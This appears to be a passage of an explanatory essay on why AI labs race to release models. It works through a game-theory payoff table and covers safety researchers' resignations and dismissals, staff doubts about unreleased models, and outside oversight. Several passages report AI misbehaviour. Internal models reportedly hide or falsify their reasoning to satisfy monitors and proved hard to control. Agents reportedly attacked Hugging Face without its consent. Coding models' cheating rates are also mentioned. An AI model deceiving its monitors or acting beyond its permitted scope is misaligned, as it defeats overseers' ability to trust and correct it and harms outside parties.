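Anthropic's reasoning is a version of a standard problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. In an example with invented figures, two firms, A and B, each have a new model that needs six more months of safety work, and customers are worth 12 in total. If the firms release at the same time, each gets 6. If one releases first, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each early release also takes 2 from each firm, because accidents frighten customers away from AI in general.

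| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had waited. This can happen even if the engineers at both firms know that their models are not ready.

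Anthropic's argument is about safety as well as money. It writes that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is plausible but convenient, because every firm can believe that it is the careful one. A firm that stays in the race also pushes its rivals to move faster. In February Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

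### What the payoff table leaves out

The table leaves out harm to everyone except the two firms. Suppose each early release does 6 worth of damage to other people. When both firms release, the public loses 12, and liability law can give the firms a reason to care that they otherwise lack. If courts make a firm pay for half the damage its release causes, releasing costs it 3. If the rival waits, releasing is then worth 5 and waiting is worth 6. If the rival releases, releasing is worth −1 and waiting is worth 0. Waiting is now better in both cases, and in this example any payment above 2 is enough.

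Customers can have the same effect. If most of them wanted a reliable product enough to wait for it, an early release might attract extra business worth only 1 instead of 4. Releasing alone would then bring 7 − 2 = 5, again less than 6. If the rival had released first, waiting would bring 5 − 2 = 3 and releasing would bring 2. A firm's reputation works in a similar way. Cruise's dealings with regulators did it more damage than its software fault did.

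These forces are real, and they are the best argument against the view that competition must always defeat safety. But they work slowly, as Barak argued markets and institutions generally do, and a lawsuit usually comes long after a release. They also fail for the largest harms, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

The table also covers only a single choice between waiting and releasing. Real firms face this choice repeatedly, so each can offer to wait as long as the other does, which is roughly what Anthropic offers in its second promise. Such a deal requires a way to check that the rival is waiting. Firms can also limit a release, as Anthropic did by selling Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model was several months ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, so a short delay was unlikely to lose Anthropic many customers. Its restraint in April is therefore weak evidence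 of what it would do with a rival close behind.

### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, which is the reasoning in the payoff table. He added that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

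Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate about future systems, not a test result. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that he judged current models to be low-risk. His reply still weakens the claim that engineers have the knowledge they need, because he is responsible for this research at Anthropic and says they don't.

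David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch without taking enough care. Simon (2026) interviewed him for NPR, the American public radio network, in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

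Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that OpenAI looks for problems after release and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. In 2019, LeCun defended a very similar approach, saying that engineering normally works this way. Robinson agreed that OpenAI had thrived on it, so the two men disagree more about how much damage the next mistake could do than about how AI companies behave.

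### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company can use its engineers' judgement only if they feel able to express it. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

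Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the non-profit it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also warn in the letter that the company's statements about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

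Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to punish leaks, and safety researchers can break rules. But the warning in the letter could be correct even if OpenAI's account is true, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safer to say less to outside investigators.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people described the debates to Mills. They said the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the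 companies to stop training new models.

According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

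This report draws on two dozen people, a large number of sources for a news story, and they know about debates that the public can't see. But some of them work outside the two companies, and the report contains no test results that others could check. The available measurements, such as Epoch AI's index and the cheating rates of released coding models, cover models that the companies have already described in public. Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos Preview is a judgement based partly on tests, and the company admitted that it was relying more on subjective judgement because many of its tests had become too easy for the model.

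If these sources are right, their account supports the claim that companies release only safe systems, at least so far, because these models remain unreleased. It also counts against the claim that engineers know how to make them safe. Unreleased models can still do harm. Mills notes that they were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a company that had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. Anthropic accepts this point in its reply to Axios. Restricting a dangerous model to a company's own staff protects the public only if the company can also control what the model does during internal use.

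### Who else could decide

Microsoft has proposed stricter rules for the models themselves. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes a draft that ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can succeed only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The code would give more authority to the people supervising a model, but Microsoft would still write the rules and judge whether its models were ready. Microsoft also has to make its models obey the code, and Replit's customer could not get a model to obey instructions even by writing them in capital letters.

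A June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving American officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

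Early access lets officials find dangers that a company missed or ignored, and a rule that applies to every company removes the advantage of releasing first. But the export controls restricted people by nationality, so they are not evidence that officials had found a fault in Fable 5's safeguards. A government may also have aims other than safety, and it needs experts who can judge a model at least as well as the company's engineers.

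In its February policy, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make a safety case for their systems and whether that case is good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on its own models. The policy requires an outside review only for a highly capable model whose public risk report leaves out important information.
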